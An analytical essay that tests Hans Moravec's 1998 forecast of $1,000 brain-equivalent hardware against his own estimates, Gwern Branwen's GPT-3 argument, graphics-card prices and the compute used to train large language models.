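# Did the computing power behind large language models arrive on Moravec's 1998 schedule?

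## What Moravec forecast in 1998 and how he reached the date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in 1998 that hardware able to match the human brain would reach cheap computers in the 2020s. The forecast gained new readers from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next). The essayist Gwern Branwen and others argued that GPT-3 and its successors proved Moravec right. Others have called him late, lucky or wrong. These commentators often address different questions: how much computing it takes to match a brain, when that much became cheap, and what happened once it did.

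Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two numbers or storing the result. Engineers now rate AI chips in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOPs) a machine performs each second. The two units do not convert exactly. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, equals 10^14 FLOP/s. The rough empirical relationship in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

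### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) starts from computer vision. Thirty years of work had shown that a program with 1 MIPS could track a white line, one with 100 MIPS could follow a road, and one with about 10,000 MIPS would pick out three-dimensional objects in clutter. To extend this scale to a whole human being, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers had already reproduced, and he chose the retina.

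About a million nerve fibers leave the human retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the whole sheet refreshes its report about ten times a second. A robot vision program spends about 100 instructions on one such detection. So the retina's work costs

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

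1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

That is the retina extrapolation, and in the debate over his forecast, "brain-equivalent hardware" means a computer of that speed. The last step, from retina to brain, is somewhat imprecise. Moravec described a retina less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, so its volume is less than 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain is more than 30,000 times as large. Ratios of 50,000 and 100,000 would both fit that description. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges."

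Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumes efficient programs that imitate the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time, without simulating the workings of each cell. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

In the journal's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain. The retina is flat, highly optimized and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. Sandberg offered another estimate, based on about 100 million cortical columns (clusters of around 100 neurons) joined by 10^14 links, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.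 Sandberg also thought neuron count was a better multiplier than volume. By Sandberg's numbers, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so this method would lower the target to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

Moravec gave an evolutionary reason for scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice their size, so natural selection should maximize computation per unit of volume. He conceded that the retina might be an unusual sample and that he could not tell whether this made his estimate of 100 million MIPS too high or too low. Because vision matters so much and the retina must be thin, its neurons may have evolved to be unusually tightly packed, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent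 and may have evolved better designs, in which case the estimate is too low.

One of his two cross-checks used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had kept to roughly that ratio throughout their history. The match depends on the figure of one byte per synapse, which Moravec simply assumed.

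The other was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or 1/30 of a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the near-even match as support for the estimate. This support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed, an efficiency of 1/3 might have looked plausible too.

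### Why the date hangs on a $1,000 machine

The fastest experimental supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough to imitate a person within a decade, but he did not expect anyone to use them for that when physics and mathematics had problems that nothing else could solve. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000." His forecast is therefore about price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. He was also predicting what later writers call a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power for an advance exists but nobody uses it for that purpose.

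One commentator, David Villa, asked why $20 million would be too much to spend to prove that human-level AI was possible, or $30 or $40 million to surpass it. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions. He said governments had funded atomic physics on a grand scale only because of the bomb, and hardly anyone expected anything comparable from AI. Because computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money, he was content to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020."

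### Working out the date

In the paper, Moravec predicted that cheap brain-equivalent computers would appear "in the 2020s" if progress continued at its current rate. He also wrote that if new kinds of components sped up progress further, home computers would reach brain-equivalent power, 100 million MIPS, "before 2030." Both dates are for hardware, and Moravec usually allowed longer for intelligence. In the same paper, he expected machines to overtake the last human strengths within another half century, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence in 2050. His forecast of "AI around 2020," in the reply to Villa, is hard to reconcile with these later dates.

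Calculating a date from a price trend requires a starting speed, a target and a doubling time. Moravec reported that the doubling time was two years in the decades after the war, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. His paper gives a starting speed of 500 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. But 500 MIPS was the power available to an individual AI program, and such computers could cost several thousand dollars. A starting speed in MIPS per $1,000 fits his price condition better. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a table of computer prices in *The Progress of Computing* (2002), much of it from Moravec's own data. It lists a 1997 Gateway G6-200 with 350 MIPS for $2,950, or about 119 MIPS per $1,000. Starting from that figure, reaching the target takes 19.7 doublings.

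| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MIPS in 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 119 MIPS per $1,000 in 1997 | 19.7 | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |

Changing the starting machine moves the date by one to three years, but changing the doubling time moves it by almost two decades. Moravec took all three doubling times from the historical record. A method like this can narrow the date to a generation, but it can't distinguish 2020 from 2029.

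Doubling every 12 months, "the present rate" taken literally, would reach Moravec's target by about 2017, before the 2020s he forecast. Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, read a date of around 2020 off his graph. His forecast of the 2020s fits a doubling time closer to 18 months, so it left room for a slowdown, whether or not he intended to. Eighteen months was also better supported by the data. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, compared several datasets and found that MIPS per dollar had grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s, a doubling every 18 months. Nordhaus measured growth of 80 percent a year for 1990 to 2001, a doubling every 14 months. Using that rate and a target ten times Moravec's, he projected that a machine with human computing capacity would cost around $2,000 by 2025.

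Even a large error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date by relatively few years. If matching the brain required Sandberg's 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate, computing power would have to double another 6.6 times. That would take about seven years at the fastest of Moravec's rates and thirteen at the slowest.

### The big freeze and the factory

AI did not advance steadily from 1960, as it should have if cheap computing drives progress in the field. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed this to what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in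 the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Around 1990 the price could hardly fall further, so AI programs began to benefit from every gain in hardware. The power available to them rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country. Chess programs had avoided the freeze because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

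The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if the speed of each researcher's computer sets the pace, one shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model in which the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year to run, would wait until year 20 for a computer at that price to reach 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with $10 million a year of computing each would have that power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. The model also shows why he gave money so little weight, since a hundredfold increase in spending per researcher brought the date forward by only six years.

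Hanson's other objection was harder to answer. Progress in chess, vision and speech had tracked processor speed, but he argued that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because speed seemed to limit them. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, which a faster machine does not supply. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone suddenly gave a few researchers vast computing power, but held that, as things stood, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI."

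Moravec expected robots to get their knowledge from training done on larger computers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model by adjusting it to examples, and inference compute is the number used to run the finished model. Moravec noticed that robots, unlike animals, need not each learn for themselves. Big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that fits in a robot, would process large sets of training examples and copy the results into any number of modest machines.

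So the 100 million MIPS is the speed needed for inference. A factory computer for robots of that class would run at 100 billion MIPS, or 10^17 instructions per second. At the same price-performance, it would cost about $1 million when the robot's own computer cost $1,000. Moravec gave the factory computer's speed but not how long it would run, so we can't calculate the amount of training compute from his remark.

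### Earlier versions of the forecast

The 1998 numbers were his third set. In April 2004 Moravec, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back over how they had changed.

| Version | Method | Operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 essay | Switching operations in the brain, compared with computer circuits | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
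| 1988 book, *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | By about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 book, *Robot* | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo-style project and hoped instead for a supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he turned to cheap machines. According to the 2004 account, which has no fourth estimate, several supercomputers had by then passed the 1988 target of 10 trillion operations per second, but none was available for robotics. One was a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes that Virginia Tech had built for about six million dollars.

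By this account, the goal became a hundred times harder between the two books, requiring ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but the date barely moved. Moravec credited data from the 1990s, which showed the cost of computing falling faster than before. The harder goal and the faster fall in cost were both large revisions that happened to cancel out, which is a reason not to treat the similar dates in the two books as independent confirmation of "about 2030".

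Moravec's 2004 account also differs from *Mind Children* as later readers quote it. In the quoted passage, he expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000. The two prices may be compatible. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold fall in price takes between six and seven years, so a $1,000 machine in 2030 implies a $10,000 one in about 2023, which is within the range of dates he recalled. But if the quoted price is right, the goal became only ten times harder between the two books.

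## The argument that GPT-3 arrived on Moravec's schedule

Gwern Branwen made the best-known case that Moravec's forecast was coming true in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay is mostly about GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May, and Moravec takes up only a few paragraphs of it. Branwen did not set out the argument about him in steps, but it comes to this:

1. What AI can do depends mainly on how much computing power its researchers can use.
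2. The owners of supercomputers would not lend them to AI researchers for the years of trial and error that the work required.
3. Progress therefore had to wait until enough power was cheap, which for Moravec meant about $1,000.
4. On Moravec's price trend, that sum would buy the power of a lizard's or a mouse's brain in the 2010s and of a human brain in the 2020s.
5. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that usually marks the start of the boom in neural networks, on a machine costing about $1,500.
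6. GPT-3 followed in 2020.
7. So the dates fit.

### Does ability follow computing power?

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. The scaling hypothesis, as Branwen states it, is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train larger networks on more data for more sophisticated behavior to emerge without anyone designing it. The main evidence was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Its design was much the same as GPT-2's, but it had 117 times as many parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that OpenAI had not built in. Branwen had suspected that the gains from size would tail off before 100 billion parameters, and admitted doubting the hypothesis for years.

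Earlier researchers had far less computing power. The computer scientist Peter Norvig recalled that around 1981 he and fellow graduate students built a neural network, ran it on a real problem for a night and a day, and gave up when it had not settled on a solution. Branwen estimates that a single AI chip from 2020 could do the same arithmetic in under a millisecond. Norvig thought computing power was the biggest difference between that failure and later success, but he also credited ImageNet, a large database of labeled pictures, and several small improvements in training. His account supports the view that a lack of computing power was one of several things holding neural networks back, which is a weaker premise than Branwen's.

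### Why nobody used the supercomputers

If AI had to wait for cheap machines, there must have been a hardware overhang in the meantime. In June 1999 Jim Gray, a computer scientist known for his work on databases, joked about how little AI had achieved with the available hardware. An optimistic estimate of the computing power a brain requires implied that desktop computers should have been about as intelligent as a spider or a frog, and supercomputers close to human. Since they plainly were not, Gray concluded that the field was missing something fundamental and needed radically new software.

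Branwen replied that nobody was trying to build AI on supercomputers. Gray was right that the programs running on them in 1999 would never lead to AI. Researchers already knew about neural networks, but they had no owner willing to tie up a supercomputer for years while they worked out the details. Things had changed little by 2020. On Summit, one of the largest American supercomputers, Branwen could find deep learning research (work with large neural networks) only in materials science and biology, apart from one paper that used Summit to train a video classifier.

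Moravec's own experience complicates this reply. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he recalled that a handful of AI laboratories did get Connection Machines, parallel computers with 4,096 small processors. He spent part of a 1992 sabbatical trying half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on one, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. Other users had the same trouble, and the machines mostly went unused. He also blamed John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and others for teaching generations of students that they did not need more power. So even researchers who had unusual hardware could not always use it, and many others did not ask for it.

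Branwen also thought that GPT-3 "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources and scientific budgets. That goes too far if "decades ago" means the 1990s. Gray's supercomputers might well have done cleverer things than they did, but they could not have produced GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. One of the fastest supercomputers of 1998, at 3 million MIPS, would have needed more than 3,000 years, counting one instruction as one FLOP, and a hundred of them together would have needed more than 30. If supercomputers had then doubled in speed every year, a single 2008 machine could have trained GPT-3 in about three years.

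### A student's computer and a company's budget

AlexNet fits Moravec's price condition closely. It ran on two GTX 580 graphics cards, made for video games, with a list price of $500 each. Branwen estimates that the whole computer cost perhaps $1,500 in 2012, or about $1,025 in 1998 dollars by the essay's inflation figures. Only the price matches, because Moravec had named $1,000 as the price of a machine with human brainpower, and AlexNet sorted photographs. Still, it is a good example of an advance that came once a student could afford the hardware.

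GPT-3 is a poor example of the same thing. Training it cost around $5 million at list prices, and OpenAI did not wait for the cost to fall to $1,000. Branwen would probably agree, since the essay also argues that willingness to spend, more than hardware, was holding AI back by 2020. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the machines, money and staff to build such a model, but in Branwen's view they did not believe in scaling. If that is right, the date of GPT-3 depended on a decision at OpenAI, and a bolder company could have built something like it a few years earlier. Moravec's price curve cannot explain why it came in 2020 rather than, say, 2017.

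The $5 million training cost does not count against Moravec's forecast either, because his $1,000 was for inference. Running GPT-3 took only a few cents of electricity per 100 pages of text. The gap between training and inference costs suggests a better reason for tying AI to cheap hardware than the reluctance of supercomputer owners. Training means running a network an enormous number of times, so the first computer fast enough to run a brain-sized network would be far too slow to train one. By the time anyone could afford to train such a network, running it would be cheap.

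### What Moravec had put a date on

Branwen summarized Moravec's schedule in two different ways in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to the introduction, computing power would become cheap enough for "insect-level" prototypes in the 2010s, and the first "sub-human" systems would become feasible in the 2020s. According to the body of the essay, computers in the range from lizard to mouse would be affordable in the 2010s, and there would be enough cheap computing power to rival a human in the 2020s.

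Moravec rated a housefly at about 100 MIPS, and by his count AI programs already had 500 MIPS in 1998, so insect-scale computing came well before the 2010s. Lizard-scale computing fits that decade better. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he put a lizard-scale mind at tens of billions of calculations per second, or tens of thousands of MIPS. If the 119 MIPS that $1,000 bought in 1997 doubled every 18 months, $1,000 would buy 10,000 MIPS by about 2007 and 30,000 by 2009.

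A more important difference is that the introduction gives dates for systems, while Moravec's 1998 paper gives them for hardware. GPT-3 is a system, and it was certainly sub-human in 2020, so it can confirm the introduction's version. But that version is easy to confirm, since Deep Blue was also sub-human in 1997 at everything except chess. Moravec's estimate that a brain stores 100 million megabytes lets us place GPT-3 a little more exactly. The model took up 500 to 800 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of that, and at his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS it would rank well above a lizard. This comparison is loose, since nobody has shown that a byte in a neural network is equivalent to a synapse.

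GPT-3 cannot confirm Moravec's 1998 claim or the version in the body of Branwen's essay. Both are about how much computing power a small sum would buy in the 2020s, so they can only be tested against prices. A language model could have appeared in 2020 even with hardware far behind his schedule, if someone had paid enough, and it might not have appeared even with hardware far ahead of schedule.

The systems Moravec dated elsewhere were robots. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with roughly the mind of a lizard to be vacuuming and taking out the garbage by 2010, and a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040, although he also gave 2050 as the date when computers would start to rival human intelligence. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* puts the lizard-scale robots in 2020. GPT-3 only writes text, so it is not evidence for any of these dates.

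Branwen ended the passage on Moravec by saying that his forecast had 28 years left to run, but did not explain the number. It probably comes from a line Branwen quoted earlier, in which Moravec predicted that things would go much faster in the next fifty years than in the last fifty. Fifty years from 1998 is 2048, which was 28 years away in 2020. If so, Branwen took GPT-3 as a sign that the forecast was on course and left the arrival of fully intelligent machines to be judged by 2048.

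### What nobody predicted

Looking back over the 2010s, Branwen found the progress "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to the right people. But Branwen also knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. Both statements can be true, because Moravec had the direction right and named a decade, but nobody knew what a network of a given size could do. The right people are also easier to pick out afterwards. For example, a reader who had listened to Moravec in 1974 would have expected the hardware within about ten years, given an Apollo-sized budget.

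What researchers could predict by 2020 was a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI had found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and Branwen used the formula

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would bring the loss down to about 1.24. The formula does not translate a loss of 1.24 into abilities, and Branwen knew of nobody who could.

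In a footnote, Branwen used the same formula to ask how much compute it would take to predict text as well as a person does. The few available comparisons suggested that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which would put human loss at around 0.86. Solving

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

gives x ≈ 2.2 million. Such a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute, and at 2020 prices it would cost on the order of $10 trillion. Branwen assumed that the cost of a given level of performance would halve every 16 months, which brings the bill down to about $1 billion by 2038. If the largest training runs instead kept doubling every 3.4 months, one of them would reach the target in 2027, but Branwen noted that most people expected that trend to break down soon.

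These estimates date from 2020, and Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible. Because the exponent in the formula is so small, the result depends almost entirely on the guess that GPT-3 made twice the human error. At one and a half times the human error, the multiple falls from 2.2 million to under 5,000, and at three times it rises to almost 9 billion. The calculation also assumes the model's design stays the same, and Branwen thought GPT-3's design was already obsolete.

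The footnote does not contradict Moravec, who never estimated the cost of training. But by Branwen's own figures, brain-equivalent hardware could become cheap in the 2020s while human-level text prediction remained unachievable until the late 2030s, unless somebody was willing to spend far more than $1 billion on it.

### Later praise

*Mind Children*, published in 1988, forecasts that personal computers will match human computing power in forty years and that machines will surpass people in every important way in about fifty, around 2038. Some of Moravec's admirers have since credited him with a bolder forecast of human-level AI in 2028. They cite a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years," but that heading refers to the forecast about computing power.

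Branwen returned to the subject in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list written hurriedly that April after another journalist had arranged to interview Moravec. Branwen generated the questions with a ready-made "interview prompt," so some of the wording may not reflect a considered judgment. One question asks why Moravec had kept silent for almost two decades "despite your vindication." Another calls his 1988 prediction of about 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate," though that was an easier forecast than the one he made in 1998. Branwen also asks where GPT-3 belongs among Moravec's lizard, mouse, monkey and human generations of robots, which the 2020 essay had not settled.

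Below these questions Branwen printed a revised list by GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model that had generated objections to the original. The sharpest question about the forecast appears only on the model's list: which part of it was "genuinely right," and which part "accidentally right"? Another is whether Moravec underestimated how far text, images and video from the internet could substitute for physical experience. In 1998 he told Hanson he hoped to reach AI through a commercial robot industry, because robots cannot leave the hard parts of a problem to people. Even if GPT-3 arrived on schedule, it learned from text alone rather than through the robotics work he expected to lead to AI.

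## Checking the forecast against prices, chips and training runs

Moravec's hardware forecast is fairly easy to check because manufacturers publish the speed and launch price of their graphics cards. Researchers run neural networks on these cards, which do far more arithmetic per dollar than a computer's main processor. The test is to find the first card that reached 10^14 operations per second for about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. That equals about $1,550 in September 2018, $1,950 in January 2025 and $2,050 in July 2026, according to the consumer price table on US Inflation Calculator.

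### The first cards to pass

The date depends on which kind of arithmetic is counted. Graphics chips usually work on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. In 2018 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, began adding circuits to its gaming cards that multiply grids of 16-bit numbers at once. These numbers are accurate to only about three digits, but that is enough for neural networks.

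The first card to pass in 32-bit arithmetic was the RTX 5090, which NVIDIA rates at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives its launch price as $1,999 and its release date as January 30 (2025). The card therefore cost $1,026 in 1998 dollars and arrived in the middle of Moravec's decade.

The RTX 2080 Ti reached the forecast level in 16-bit matrix arithmetic when it was released in September 2018, according to the release date in PCGamesN's *Nvidia Turing GPU*. NVIDIA rated its own version at 113.8 trillion FLOP/s and sold it for $1,199. But the card reaches that speed only if it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits, which lets rounding errors build up. Training usually needs 32-bit totals, which halve the card's speed. With 32-bit totals, the first card to reach the forecast level was the RTX 4090, released in October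 2022.

| Card | On sale | Launch price | In 1998 dollars | 32-bit | 16-bit matrix, 16-bit totals | 16-bit matrix, 32-bit totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580s (AlexNet) | Nov 2010 | $998 | $743 | 3.2 | none | none |
| GTX 1080 Ti | Mar 2017 | $699 | $467 | 11.3 | none | none |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Sep 2018 | $1,199 | $774 | 14.2 | 113.8 | 56.9 |
| RTX 3090 | Sep 2020 | $1,499 | $939 | 35.6 | 142.3 | 71.2 |
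| RTX 4090 | Oct 2022 | $1,599 | $875 | 82.6 | 330.3 | 165.2 |
| RTX 5090 | Jan 2025 | $1,999 | $1,026 | 104.8 | 419 | 209.5 |

*Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.*

AlexNet's two cards have no matrix circuits, so their rating is the same either way. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* lists 512 arithmetic units running at 1.544 billion ticks a second, or 1.58 trillion FLOP/s for one card and 3.2 trillion for the pair. That is about 1/30 of brain-equivalent hardware, the same fraction Moravec credited to Deep Blue at chess. Moravec put the mouse's brain at a thousandth of the size of the human brain in a reply to one of his 1998 commentators, so on his scale AlexNet's hardware was equivalent to about 30 mouse brains.

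Moravec forecast the price of a whole computer, and a graphics card is only one part. A buyer with $1,950 in January 2025 could have bought the RTX 5080 for $999 and spent the rest on the other parts, but that card does only 56.3 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI's inputs, studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. At that rate, the complete $1,000 computer Moravec forecast would arrive in about 2027, before his deadline of 2030.

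The 1988 forecast set an easier target, 10^13 operations per second. *Mind Children*, as later readers quote it, expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that speed by 2030. The GTX 1080 Ti passed it in March 2017 for $699, when $1,000 of 1988 money was worth about $2,060. The hardware came at least thirteen years early, so 2030 was much too cautious an estimate. The quoted passage also expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the same speed before 2010, and Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster did so by 2004.

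### Why a FLOP is not an instruction

These results count one FLOP as one of Moravec's instructions. The two ratings come from different kinds of measurement. Moravec took his MIPS for recent machines from benchmark suites, sets of test programs that exercise the memory as well as the processor, and he considered them representative of the speed most programs get. A graphics card's rating is a theoretical peak. It multiplies the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed, and then by two, because each unit can do a multiplication and an addition in the same tick. For the RTX 5090:

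21,760 units × 2.407 × 10^9 ticks per second × 2 = 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

A program gets that speed only if every unit has both a multiplication and an addition to do at every tick. The card's memory delivers 1,792 gigabytes a second, or 448 billion 32-bit numbers, so the program has to use each number about 230 times to keep the units busy. Neural networks can come fairly close to that speed because they multiply large grids of numbers, using each number in many sums. A program that works through a long chain of decisions leaves most of the card idle.

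Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for general work, and he used the higher figure when comparing it with Kasparov. By the same rule, a graphics card running a neural network should get its full rating for matrix arithmetic, provided that neural networks are the right program for imitating a brain. But Moravec defined his target as the smallest universal computer that could imitate a person, and on general work a graphics card falls far short of 100 million MIPS.

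One of the 1998 commentators, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, objected that the paper assumed the cheap machine would be a general-purpose one. He guessed that a desktop computer with $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips added would match Deep Blue without being limited to chess. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, citing the graphics chips then appearing in personal computers, but he suspected the advantage would be fleeting. He was wrong, and his forecast held up because of it, since the 2025 date depends on graphics chips having kept their lead.

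Most of the progress toward Moravec's target in the price record falls in the period when the record switches from measured speed on ordinary programs to peak speed on graphics chips, so nobody can say exactly how much of that progress is real and how much comes from the change in measurement. The Gateway computer of 1997 gave 119 MIPS per $1,000, and AlexNet's graphics cards gave the equivalent of 4.3 million in 2010. Taken at face value, that is a 36,000-fold gain in thirteen years, a doubling every ten or eleven months. From AlexNet's cards to the RTX 5090, the gain was only 24-fold in fourteen years, a doubling about every three years.

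Sandberg had warned that MIPS might not be a useful measure for comparing very different systems, and expected estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If a card's peak speed is ten times its useful speed, the 32-bit date moves from 2025 to about 2033. If 100 million MIPS equals about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as in AI Impacts' conversion, the RTX 3090 reached that level in 2020.

### The missing memory

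Memory has not kept pace with speed, although Moravec expected it to because customers would insist on it. The RTX 5090, which uses up the whole $1,000, has 32 gigabytes of memory, while he called for 100 terabytes (100 million megabytes). Reaching that would take 3,125 of these cards, which would cost more than $6 million at the launch price. Between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090, speed rose 66-fold and memory only 21-fold, so memory is falling further behind.

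Disks are much cheaper. Branwen's figure for storing GPT-3, up to $30 for 500 to 800 gigabytes, implies that Moravec's $1,000 bought roughly 25 to 45 terabytes of disk in 2020. But Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per MIPS describes a machine that can scan its entire memory in about a second, and no disk can be read nearly that fast.

Even GPT-3, which needs far less than 100 terabytes, does not fit on a brain-equivalent card. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about the combined memory of eleven RTX 5090s.

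### Running and training GPT-3

To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, GPT-3 does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. A brain-equivalent machine therefore has the arithmetic speed for

10^14 ÷ (3.5 × 10^11) ≈ 286 tokens per second,

far faster than anyone reads. Memory gets in the way here too. If an RTX 5090 could somehow hold the whole model, it would still have to read all 350 gigabytes for each new token, which limits it to about five tokens per second for a single user. It could approach 286 only by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the model counted for all of them.

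Training is a much bigger job. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days come to

3,640 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds = 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

One brain-equivalent machine would need 100 years to do this. Finishing in a month would require about 1,200 such machines running at full speed, or 3,600 at a third of full speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve.

Moravec's factory computer, with 1,000 times the power of a robot's, would have trained GPT-3 in 36 days. This is a surprisingly good match for a figure he introduced with "maybe." The price is also fairly close. In 1998 dollars, a thousand $1,000 machines cost $1 million and OpenAI's bill of around $5 million comes to about $3 million, though OpenAI was paying to use computers rather than buying them.

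The match did not hold for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 67 times as much as GPT-3's. One brain-equivalent machine would need more than 6,600 years to do that much computation, 81,000 of them would need a month, and the factory computer would need six and a half years.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

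OpenAI trained its models before the necessary computing power became affordable, whereas Moravec had expected AI researchers to wait. It trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft had built for it, with 10,000 chips costing thousands of dollars each. GPT-4 needed more computing power. Even at the RTX 5090's launch price, 81,000 cards would cost $160 million. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec said that Microsoft or another company might decide to give its researchers far more computing power, but he thought this would speed up the work only somewhat.

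Cheaper chips supplied between a fifth and a third of the recent growth in training compute, and bigger budgets and longer training runs supplied the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of a well-known 2020 forecast of AI progress, puts that growth at 3.6 times a year, which is 1.85 doublings. Epoch AI found that the AI chips companies bought from 2023 to 2025 gave 49 percent more speed per dollar each year, after inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.6 doublings a year. The older rate of one doubling every 2.46 years gives 0.4 a year.

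The 49 percent figure is uncertain. Progress was minimal until mid-2024, then very fast as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The calculation also uses peak speeds, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

GPT-4 took 67 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. If OpenAI had kept to GPT-3's budget and used the same methods, it would have had to wait for computation per dollar to double six times, and could have trained GPT-4 between about 2030 and 2035. Higher spending brought the model forward by seven to twelve years. Training GPT-3 for $1,500, the cost of AlexNet's computer, would take another 11.7 doublings from 2020, until sometime in the 2040s. Better methods would shorten all these waits.

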